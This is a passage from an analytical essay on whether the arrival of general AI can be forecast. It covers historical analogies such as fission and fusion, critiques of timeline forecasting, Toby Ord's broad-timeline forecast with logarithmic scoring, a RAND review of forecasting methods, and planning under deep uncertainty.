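Aird's objection to the sample is harder to answer. Anyone who searches the history of science for embarrassing predictions will find four examples, whether experts are right 1% of the time or 99%. The examples prove that a confident expert can be badly wrong, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often that happens.

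Commenters on the post defended Yudkowsky. One pointed out that Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so in 1939 he must have lacked most of the information he needed. Another argued that if ruling out a discovery can provoke someone to make it, technology is even less predictable than Yudkowsky claimed.

Szilard's next actions support Yudkowsky better than the famous quotations do. Szilard, who had the idea of a chain reaction first and cared about it most, spent five years looking for an element that would sustain one. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, that there no longer seemed to be any need to keep it. That same month, chemists in Berlin made the discovery he had been missing, that uranium splits when neutrons hit it.

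But the bomb soon became much easier to forecast. By the summer of 1941, British physicists had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, and a government committee reported that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee expected a wait of about two and a half years, but the first test took place after four, in July 1945. That is a large error, but much smaller than the difference between two years and fifty. In less than three years, physicists had gone from no basis for a date to a rough estimate, because they had learned what they needed and how to produce it.

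AI researchers have no such figure for general AI, so their position is closer to Szilard's than the committee's. Yudkowsky's emphasis on inside knowledge also still seems right. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR's researchers had no confidence in their view of the obstacles ahead.

The essay also cites a question Yudkowsky put to a panel of well-known AI researchers who had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named moving dishes from a dishwasher to a cupboard without breaking them. Another named Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that can be interpreted only with common sense. Programs were getting 50–60% of these right, and the panellist was confident they wouldn't reach 80–90%. That prediction seems to have held for two years, but only just, since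 models reached about 90% in 2019.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't say what will be impossible in ten. This counts against confidence that AGI is far away, but it does not rule out a wide range of dates. He suggests that the best forecasters before Hiroshima or the Wright brothers' flight were probably those who said the event could be a day or decades away.

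### Does history show that such things can't be timed?

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Against AGI Timelines* goes further, arguing from the history of technology that nobody can predict when something like AGI will arrive. People who give AGI a date usually reason from the obstacles they can think of, or from not being able to think of any. Early spaceflight theorists could reason well too, and some of their designs flew, but many others have never been built. At the time, nobody could reliably tell which designs would be built, or when.

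Nuclear energy is a good example, because leading physicists misjudged it in both directions. One dismissed it as "moonshine" nine years before the first working fission reactor. Another, Homi Bhabha, predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet. Evans, in *Not even wrong*, makes a similar point about products. People dismissed aircraft, telephones and personal computers as toys before they became important, but plenty of other things that looked like useless toys never became anything more.

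If this argument from history shows that nobody could know AGI will come within ten years, it also shows that nobody could know it won't. Landau-Taylor accepts this and considers the arguments for long timelines as weak as those for short ones. His essay therefore doesn't support assuming that AGI is fifty years off.

People who find short timelines overconfident often seem to assume that there is some neutral date, comfortably far away, that everyone should believe until someone proves otherwise. It is hard to see where that date would come from. The most natural candidate is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events that haven't happened yet. If something has failed to happen in n periods, the chance that it will happen in the next m is:

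**m / (n + m + 1)**

AI became a field with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year since then as a failure gives 70 failures by 2026, and a rule that is supposed to represent knowing nothing then gives a 50% chance of success within the next 71 years, or by 2097. But it is just as reasonable to count research done instead of years. If the total amount of AI research doubles every five years, researchers will do as much in the next five years as in the whole history of the field, and the same rule gives about a 50% chance by 2031. The choice of what to count changes the date by 66 years.

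No arrival date is the default, so anyone who starts from one of those dates has to argue for it. Someone who thinks AGI is more than 80% likely within ten years may well be wrong, but they are making a claim that needs an argument, just as someone who says 2097 is.

Landau-Taylor's argument is therefore a good one against confident forecasts but a much weaker one against forecasting in general, because a forecaster who gives a wide probability distribution over arrival dates can agree with all of his examples.

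### Probabilities without a reference class or a theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, updated Knight's objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They described three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers use past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. Without past cases or a tested theory, people rely on judgement. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no tested theory of how likely it is, so they argued that estimates of the risk are guesses expressed as numbers, and that governments shouldn't base policy on them.

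Finding past cases to forecast from isn't enough, because people can usually find several sets that support different conclusions. Scott Alexander gives an example about AI risk in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. An optimist can count a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed everyone, and conclude that the danger is about 0%. A pessimist can count about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species appeared and replaced its predecessor, and conclude that the danger is about 100%.

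People can also pick a historical precedent to support the AGI date they want, citing fission, which came sooner than some leading physicists expected, or fusion, which has taken longer than forecast.

The arrival date of general AI is better suited to forecasting than human extinction is, because nobody can measure gradual progress toward extinction. Researchers can measure training compute, algorithmic progress and task time horizons, and they can score short-term forecasts of all three. They have no theory that connects these measurements to general AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies fully to that step, though much less to the measurements and short-term forecasts.

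In their later *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They base this forecast partly on the spread of electricity through factories. The comparison is reasonable, but the forecast still depends on which past cases they chose. They evidently think we can learn something about timing from history, at least about how fast technology spreads.

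Their best-known opponents, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, write in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two sides differ in basic outlook. The forecasters expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and think this will make the other side's calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide participants in the debate over general AI into "transformationalists", who believe that it is coming and will remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think the two camps disagree less about the technology than about history. The camps differ over whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology keeps accelerating or levels off. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't settle any of these questions, so Fisher and Severini want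 people other than AI experts to have more say.

A forecast by the historian Henry Adams shows how trend lines can mislead. In 1904 he noticed that coal production kept doubling, and he turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later applied the law to human thought and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. His coal figures may have been right, but they gave little support for that date because nothing connected a quantity of coal to a transformation of thought.

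Still, people who disagree about history can learn from new measurements. If AI research had continued at the same speed as AI took over more of the work, that would have been evidence against the AI Futures Project's picture. METR's rough estimate that development at Anthropic has doubled in speed is evidence for it, though the estimate could be wrong. Fisher and Severini are right that technical facts alone won't end the argument, but those facts can still change the odds.

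### From "unknown" to "far off"

Scott Alexander's essay is mainly about what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, the mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that people should therefore press ahead despite worries about extinction.

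Not knowing when AGI will arrive doesn't mean it is a long way off, though Alexander says people had reasoned that way for years. Keynes listed a European war among the things whose probability nobody could calculate, and the war began two and a half years after he published.

Part of the appeal probably comes from confusing a lack of evidence for a claim with evidence against it. Alexander recalls that early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Many took this to mean that it couldn't, though nobody had done the studies. Similarly, a lack of proof that AGI is near doesn't show that it isn't.

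Greater uncertainty should move both sceptics and enthusiasts towards the middle. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* includes a similar comment about safety, that real uncertainty would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Suppose a sceptic expects AGI in 50 years, with an 80% interval of 40 to 62 years. He gives AGI almost no chance of arriving within ten years. If he decides that nobody can forecast so precisely and widens his 80% interval to between 10 and 250 years, he has to raise that chance to 10%. An enthusiast who expects AGI in five years, give or take one, and widens her 80% interval to between 1 and 25 years has to accept a 10% chance that it takes more than 25.

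So an argument for uncertainty should reduce the sceptic's confidence about as much as the enthusiast's. In practice, people tend to use it only against the side they already disagreed with.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance can't work for dates. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a 50% chance, and his example is the nonsense question of whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". A person who knew nothing about AGI would have to give 50% to its arrival by 2040 and 50% to its arrival by 2060, which implies that it has no chance of arriving in between. To produce a timeline, a forecaster has to start from some belief about the world and defend it.

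### Three different claims

"Nobody can know when AGI will arrive" could mean that nobody can know the exact year, that nobody can give a useful probability, or that no evidence bears on the date at all. People often argue for the first claim, which is the weakest, and then act as if they had established the third.

| Argument | No exact year | No useful probability | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
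| Popper and Deutsch: future knowledge is unpredictable | yes, if AGI needs ideas nobody has had | no | no |
| Knight and Keynes: some uncertainty has no odds | yes | for precise figures, but not for ranges | no |
| Yudkowsky: even inventors misjudge nearness | yes, beyond a year or two | no | no |
| Landau-Taylor: history defies timing | yes | only for confident forecasts | no |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: no reference class or tested theory | yes | to a large extent | no |

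Hardly anyone disputes that the exact year is unknowable for now, which is why serious forecasters publish probability distributions. Popper and Deutsch offer the only reason that would hold in principle, and it applies only to ideas that nobody has had yet. The other reasons concern what people happen not to know, which can change quickly, as it did for physicists in 1941.

The real disagreement is over the claim about useful probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for it, arguing that without a theory of how much computing power is enough, any probability depends heavily on judgement. The difference between a 30% and a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 probably means very little in anyone's forecast. But 5% and 50% reflect different beliefs about whether present methods are enough, and people can use evidence to argue about that.

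Evidence does bear on the arrival date, and none of the arguments supports the claim that it doesn't. Almost everyone would expect AGI later than they do now if the best models stopped improving for ten years while developers kept spending more on them, and sooner if a model ran a large company for a year without help. Even people who call the date completely unknowable would bet heavily against AGI arriving by next Friday, and they would base that bet on evidence.

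## How much does a very uncertain forecast tell us, and how should it be used?

Even if nobody can date general AI precisely, a forecaster can still publish a wide range of dates. Toby Ord recommends this in *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years ahead. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

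### Why so wide?

Ord argues against confidence in a narrow range of dates, mainly because well-informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought that AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, and Ord thinks few people can justify that belief.

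Ord adds that many forecasters give wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top human experts was then 2030, but his 80% interval stretched past 2050. Ord reads this forecast as giving such AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence is even wider, running from 2027 to 2195, as a reader of the Forethought essay points out.

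Amodei and Erdil were predicting different things, so their disagreement is an imperfect guide to how wide a forecast should be. Ord's own milestone has a similar problem. He also describes it as the point when AI could take over, has made half of people permanently unemployable or has doubled technological progress, and readers of the Forethought essay objected that these could happen years apart. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve planners as well. For example, the date when AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans.

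According to Wiblin (2026), Ord still thought in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that self-improving AI probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. Four months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If such a report is twice as likely when transformative AI is less than five years away as when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule a 20% chance of its arriving that soon rises to 33%.

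### What is a 20% chance worth?

Someone who knows nothing about AI might spread the chance of its arrival evenly over the next hundred years, which would give it a 5% chance of arriving within five years. An even spread is only one possible starting point, since no date is the neutral default, but it provides a baseline for judging Ord's 20%.

One way to compare the two forecasts is the logarithmic score. Each forecaster gets a penalty that depends only on the probability they gave to what actually happened:

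**penalty = −log₂(probability given to what happened)**

The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. The penalty is zero for 100%, one bit for 50%, two bits for 25%, and one more bit each time the probability halves. Like the Brier score, it rewards people for stating what they really believe, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. If someone gives an event no chance and it happens, the penalty is infinite.

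| What happens within five years | Ord's penalty (20%) | Even spread's penalty (5%) | Result for Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 2.32 bits | 4.32 bits | 2 bits better |
| It doesn't arrive | 0.32 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.25 bits worse |

Ord gains eight times as much if the milestone is reached as he loses if it isn't. If the true chance is p, he breaks even when 2p = 0.25(1 − p), or when p is about 11%. His forecast therefore does better on average whenever the true chance is above 11%, even if it is well below his 20%. A forecast of 50%, roughly Kokotajlo's figure at the time for a slightly different milestone, would do better than Ord's if the true chance were above 34%.

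The same method gives a rough measure of how much information Ord's whole forecast provides. The baseline spreads 90% of the probability evenly over the next hundred years and leaves 10% for later arrival. Compared with that baseline, the dates Ord states provide about 0.7 bits on average if his probabilities are exactly right. Naming the correct year with certainty would provide 6.8 bits, so even a perfectly judged forecast of this kind supplies only about a tenth of the information needed to name the year.

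It will also be hard to tell whether Ord was right. If a reader now finds his forecast and the even spread equally credible, and transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031, she should then favour the even spread by only 54% to 46%. If it has arrived, she should favour Ord's forecast by 80% to 20%. If it hasn't, Ord's own median would also move, from 2038 to around the mid-2040s on a smooth curve through his figures. That would be slightly further away than 2038 was when he wrote.

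Ord expects many people to dismiss *AI 2027* if that year passes uneventfully, although it was meant as an illustrative scenario. When a reader asked how to explain a probability distribution to friends who don't think in statistics, Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

### Acting on a wide forecast

Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that there will be no eruption. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until general AI is nearly here, when only hasty and blunt responses will be left.

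He recommends hedging against early arrival by putting more effort into that scenario than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, while people who already work on AI risk may do too much. One reader disagreed about those working on AI risk, arguing that too few of them try to delay advanced AI and that many study problems they could solve only if it comes late.

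Ord also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and on his forecast it has a 20% chance of coming too late. This reduces its expected value by 20%, so it is still the better choice if it would do at least 25% more good than the best quick alternative, provided it arrived in time. A project that takes 12 years loses half its expected value, so it would have to do at least twice as much good as the quick alternative.

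This calculation leaves out how much an hour of work achieves at different times. Ord accepts that work on AI safety does more good while few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

Another reader accepted the wide distribution but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and he expected plans made for early arrival to remain useful if it came late. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. To be the better choice, the early project has to do four times as much good as the other on Ord's odds, but only slightly more on this reader's odds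 for the automation of AI research.

People who plan for general AI to arrive late also have to plan for a different world. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms further on, other companies may lead the field, and China may have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's politicians and companies, and be more open to ideas that have no chance now.

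### Does a wide forecast justify any plan?

If AI could arrive next year or next century, almost anyone can find a date that supports what they already wanted to do. A reader of Ord's essay complained that Anthropic and other companies reason this way. They argue that powerful AI could come soon, so responsible people should be among those building it, and then they help bring it closer. Campaigners use the same possibility to argue for a pause.

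A forecast of the date can't settle that dispute, which is mostly about whether a careful company makes the outcome safer by joining the race. But it can settle other questions, such as whether to pay for a measure that is useful only if transformative AI arrives within five years. The measure is worth paying for if the chance of arrival by then is greater than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

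| Cost as a share of the loss prevented | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | buy | buy | buy |
| 10% | don't buy | buy | buy |
| 30% | don't buy | don't buy | buy |
| 60% | don't buy | don't buy | don't buy |

People with very different timelines for general AI can agree about very cheap and very expensive measures. Their disagreement about dates matters only for measures whose costs fall in between.

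An enormous possible loss can make the forecast seem irrelevant. If someone counts human extinction as a million times worse than the cost of a measure, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify the measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. One answer is to ask how much of the loss a measure would prevent. A rule that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million, in a world where AI does arrive early, prevents only a ten-millionth of that loss, so on these figures it isn't worth its cost. Precautions can also do easily overlooked harm, for instance by favouring large companies over small ones or discouraging useful research.

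Ord's distribution does rule out some plans. A plan that works only if transformative AI arrives by 2031 has an 80% chance of failing, and one that needs 15 years without it is more likely to fail than succeed. The objection therefore applies to people who mention only the date that suits them, not to those who state the probabilities and the downsides.

### What did RAND find missing?

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the methods for forecasting AGI are immature. Most obviously, the methods have no track record, because nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI. They recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would show who forecasts well over short periods. They admit that nobody has worked out how much weight to give those people's longer-term forecasts.

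Forecasters also lack lasting measures of AI ability. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the test soon barely distinguished the best models. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to keep writing new tests and to keep some of them secret.

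The review also finds too little independent checking. Individuals or small teams build most of the influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model shows how useful such checks can be. Companies can also have too much influence over the tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of them, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

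Finally, planners lack up-to-date information about what AI can do. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow. AI companies hold the best evidence, such as the share of their research that AI does. The review recommends that they record it in a common format so that they can share it with governments later.

Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence they do have by how consistent and independent it is:

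| Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | high |
| Investment | high |
| The general shift towards earlier forecasts | high |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | medium |
| Specific arrival dates | low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | low |

The high rating for the shift in forecasts seems generous. Many forecasters use the same data and read one another's work, and the review itself warns that this can lead them to make the same mistakes. The low rating for specific dates is easier to defend because there is no track record.

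In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as they use military scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. The researchers also want forecasters to say how the odds would change under different policies. A 20% chance of early arrival doesn't help a minister choose between two laws unless she knows how each law would change the risk. The researchers describe the review as a synthesis of published work, and language models wrote most of its text under their direction. The review therefore offers considered judgements about how to plan, but no new evidence about when AI will arrive.

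### Planning without agreed odds

Engineers and policy analysts have methods for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends one called robust decision making. Analysts generate thousands of possible futures, rather than preparing for the two or three most likely, and look for a policy that does reasonably well in nearly all of them. They pay particular attention to the futures in which a policy fails, so they can revise the policy. Marchau, Walker and colleagues explain the method in detail in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*.

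A small invented example shows how it works. A research funder can spend everything on urgent projects, spend everything on building a field slowly, or do some of each. The table gives the good each plan would do, in points:

| Plan | AI arrives by 2031 | 2032–2045 | After 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent projects | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Slow building | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Some of each | 7 | 6 | 6 |

In every case, the mixed plan achieves at least 60% of what the best plan for that case would have achieved, while each of the other plans does very badly in one case. The funder can see this without assigning a probability to any date.

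The probabilities can still change which option looks best. A funder who assigns the three periods probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, close to Ord's forecast, would expect 6.4 points from slow building, 6.2 from the mixture and 4.4 from urgent projects. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same funder would expect 6.7 points from urgent projects, 6.5 from the mixture and 3.8 from slow building.

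*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing a plan that minimises regret, rather than one that maximises impact, as a common error. Ord has a point in the example, because a funder who trusts either set of odds loses 0.2 points by choosing the mixture. But a funder who specialises and has the wrong odds loses at least two points, so when nobody can say which odds are right, the mixture protects against a larger loss in exchange for a small one. This depends on the invented scores, and some projects can't be mixed because, like a book, they are of no use half finished.

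Sarma and colleagues apply the same idea to governments. They recommend hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking trends in AI and setting up forums where countries can coordinate. Governments would need these whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050. But strict safety rules for the next few years make the most sense if transformative AI comes early, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it comes late.

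*Enough about AI timelines* goes further, suggesting that people stop revising their plans with every new model and instead campaign for a pause in AI development, because a pause would help under many timelines. That may well be true, but the drawbacks of a pause depend more on timing. If dangerous AI is fifty years away, a pause now would delay useful products for little gain in safety. A commenter on the post agreed that people plan too much around one median year, and recommended planning around a distribution instead.

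### Choosing what to watch for

Planners can also decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or does more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plan that assumes general AI will arrive late.

The right signal to act on depends on the policy. For security, they recommend acting on a model's capabilities before its developer releases it, since a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages before helping workers, but they have to set up the means of providing that help years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

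They advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. A threshold is hard to define in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI reaches it. But if nobody has to act when that happens, it may be as easy to ignore as the earlier milestones. A compromise would be to require a public review within a fixed time and leave the decision to that review.

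A signal is useful only if it comes early enough. If time horizons double every four months, AI that can do three-week projects will be able to do year-long ones about 16 months later. That is long enough to test a model thoroughly or tighten security, but probably too short to pass a major law and set up an agency to enforce it. A government that wanted three years' warning of AI that can do year-long projects would have to act nine doublings earlier, when the horizon was just under four hours. On METR's 50% measure, the best models had passed that point by November 2025.
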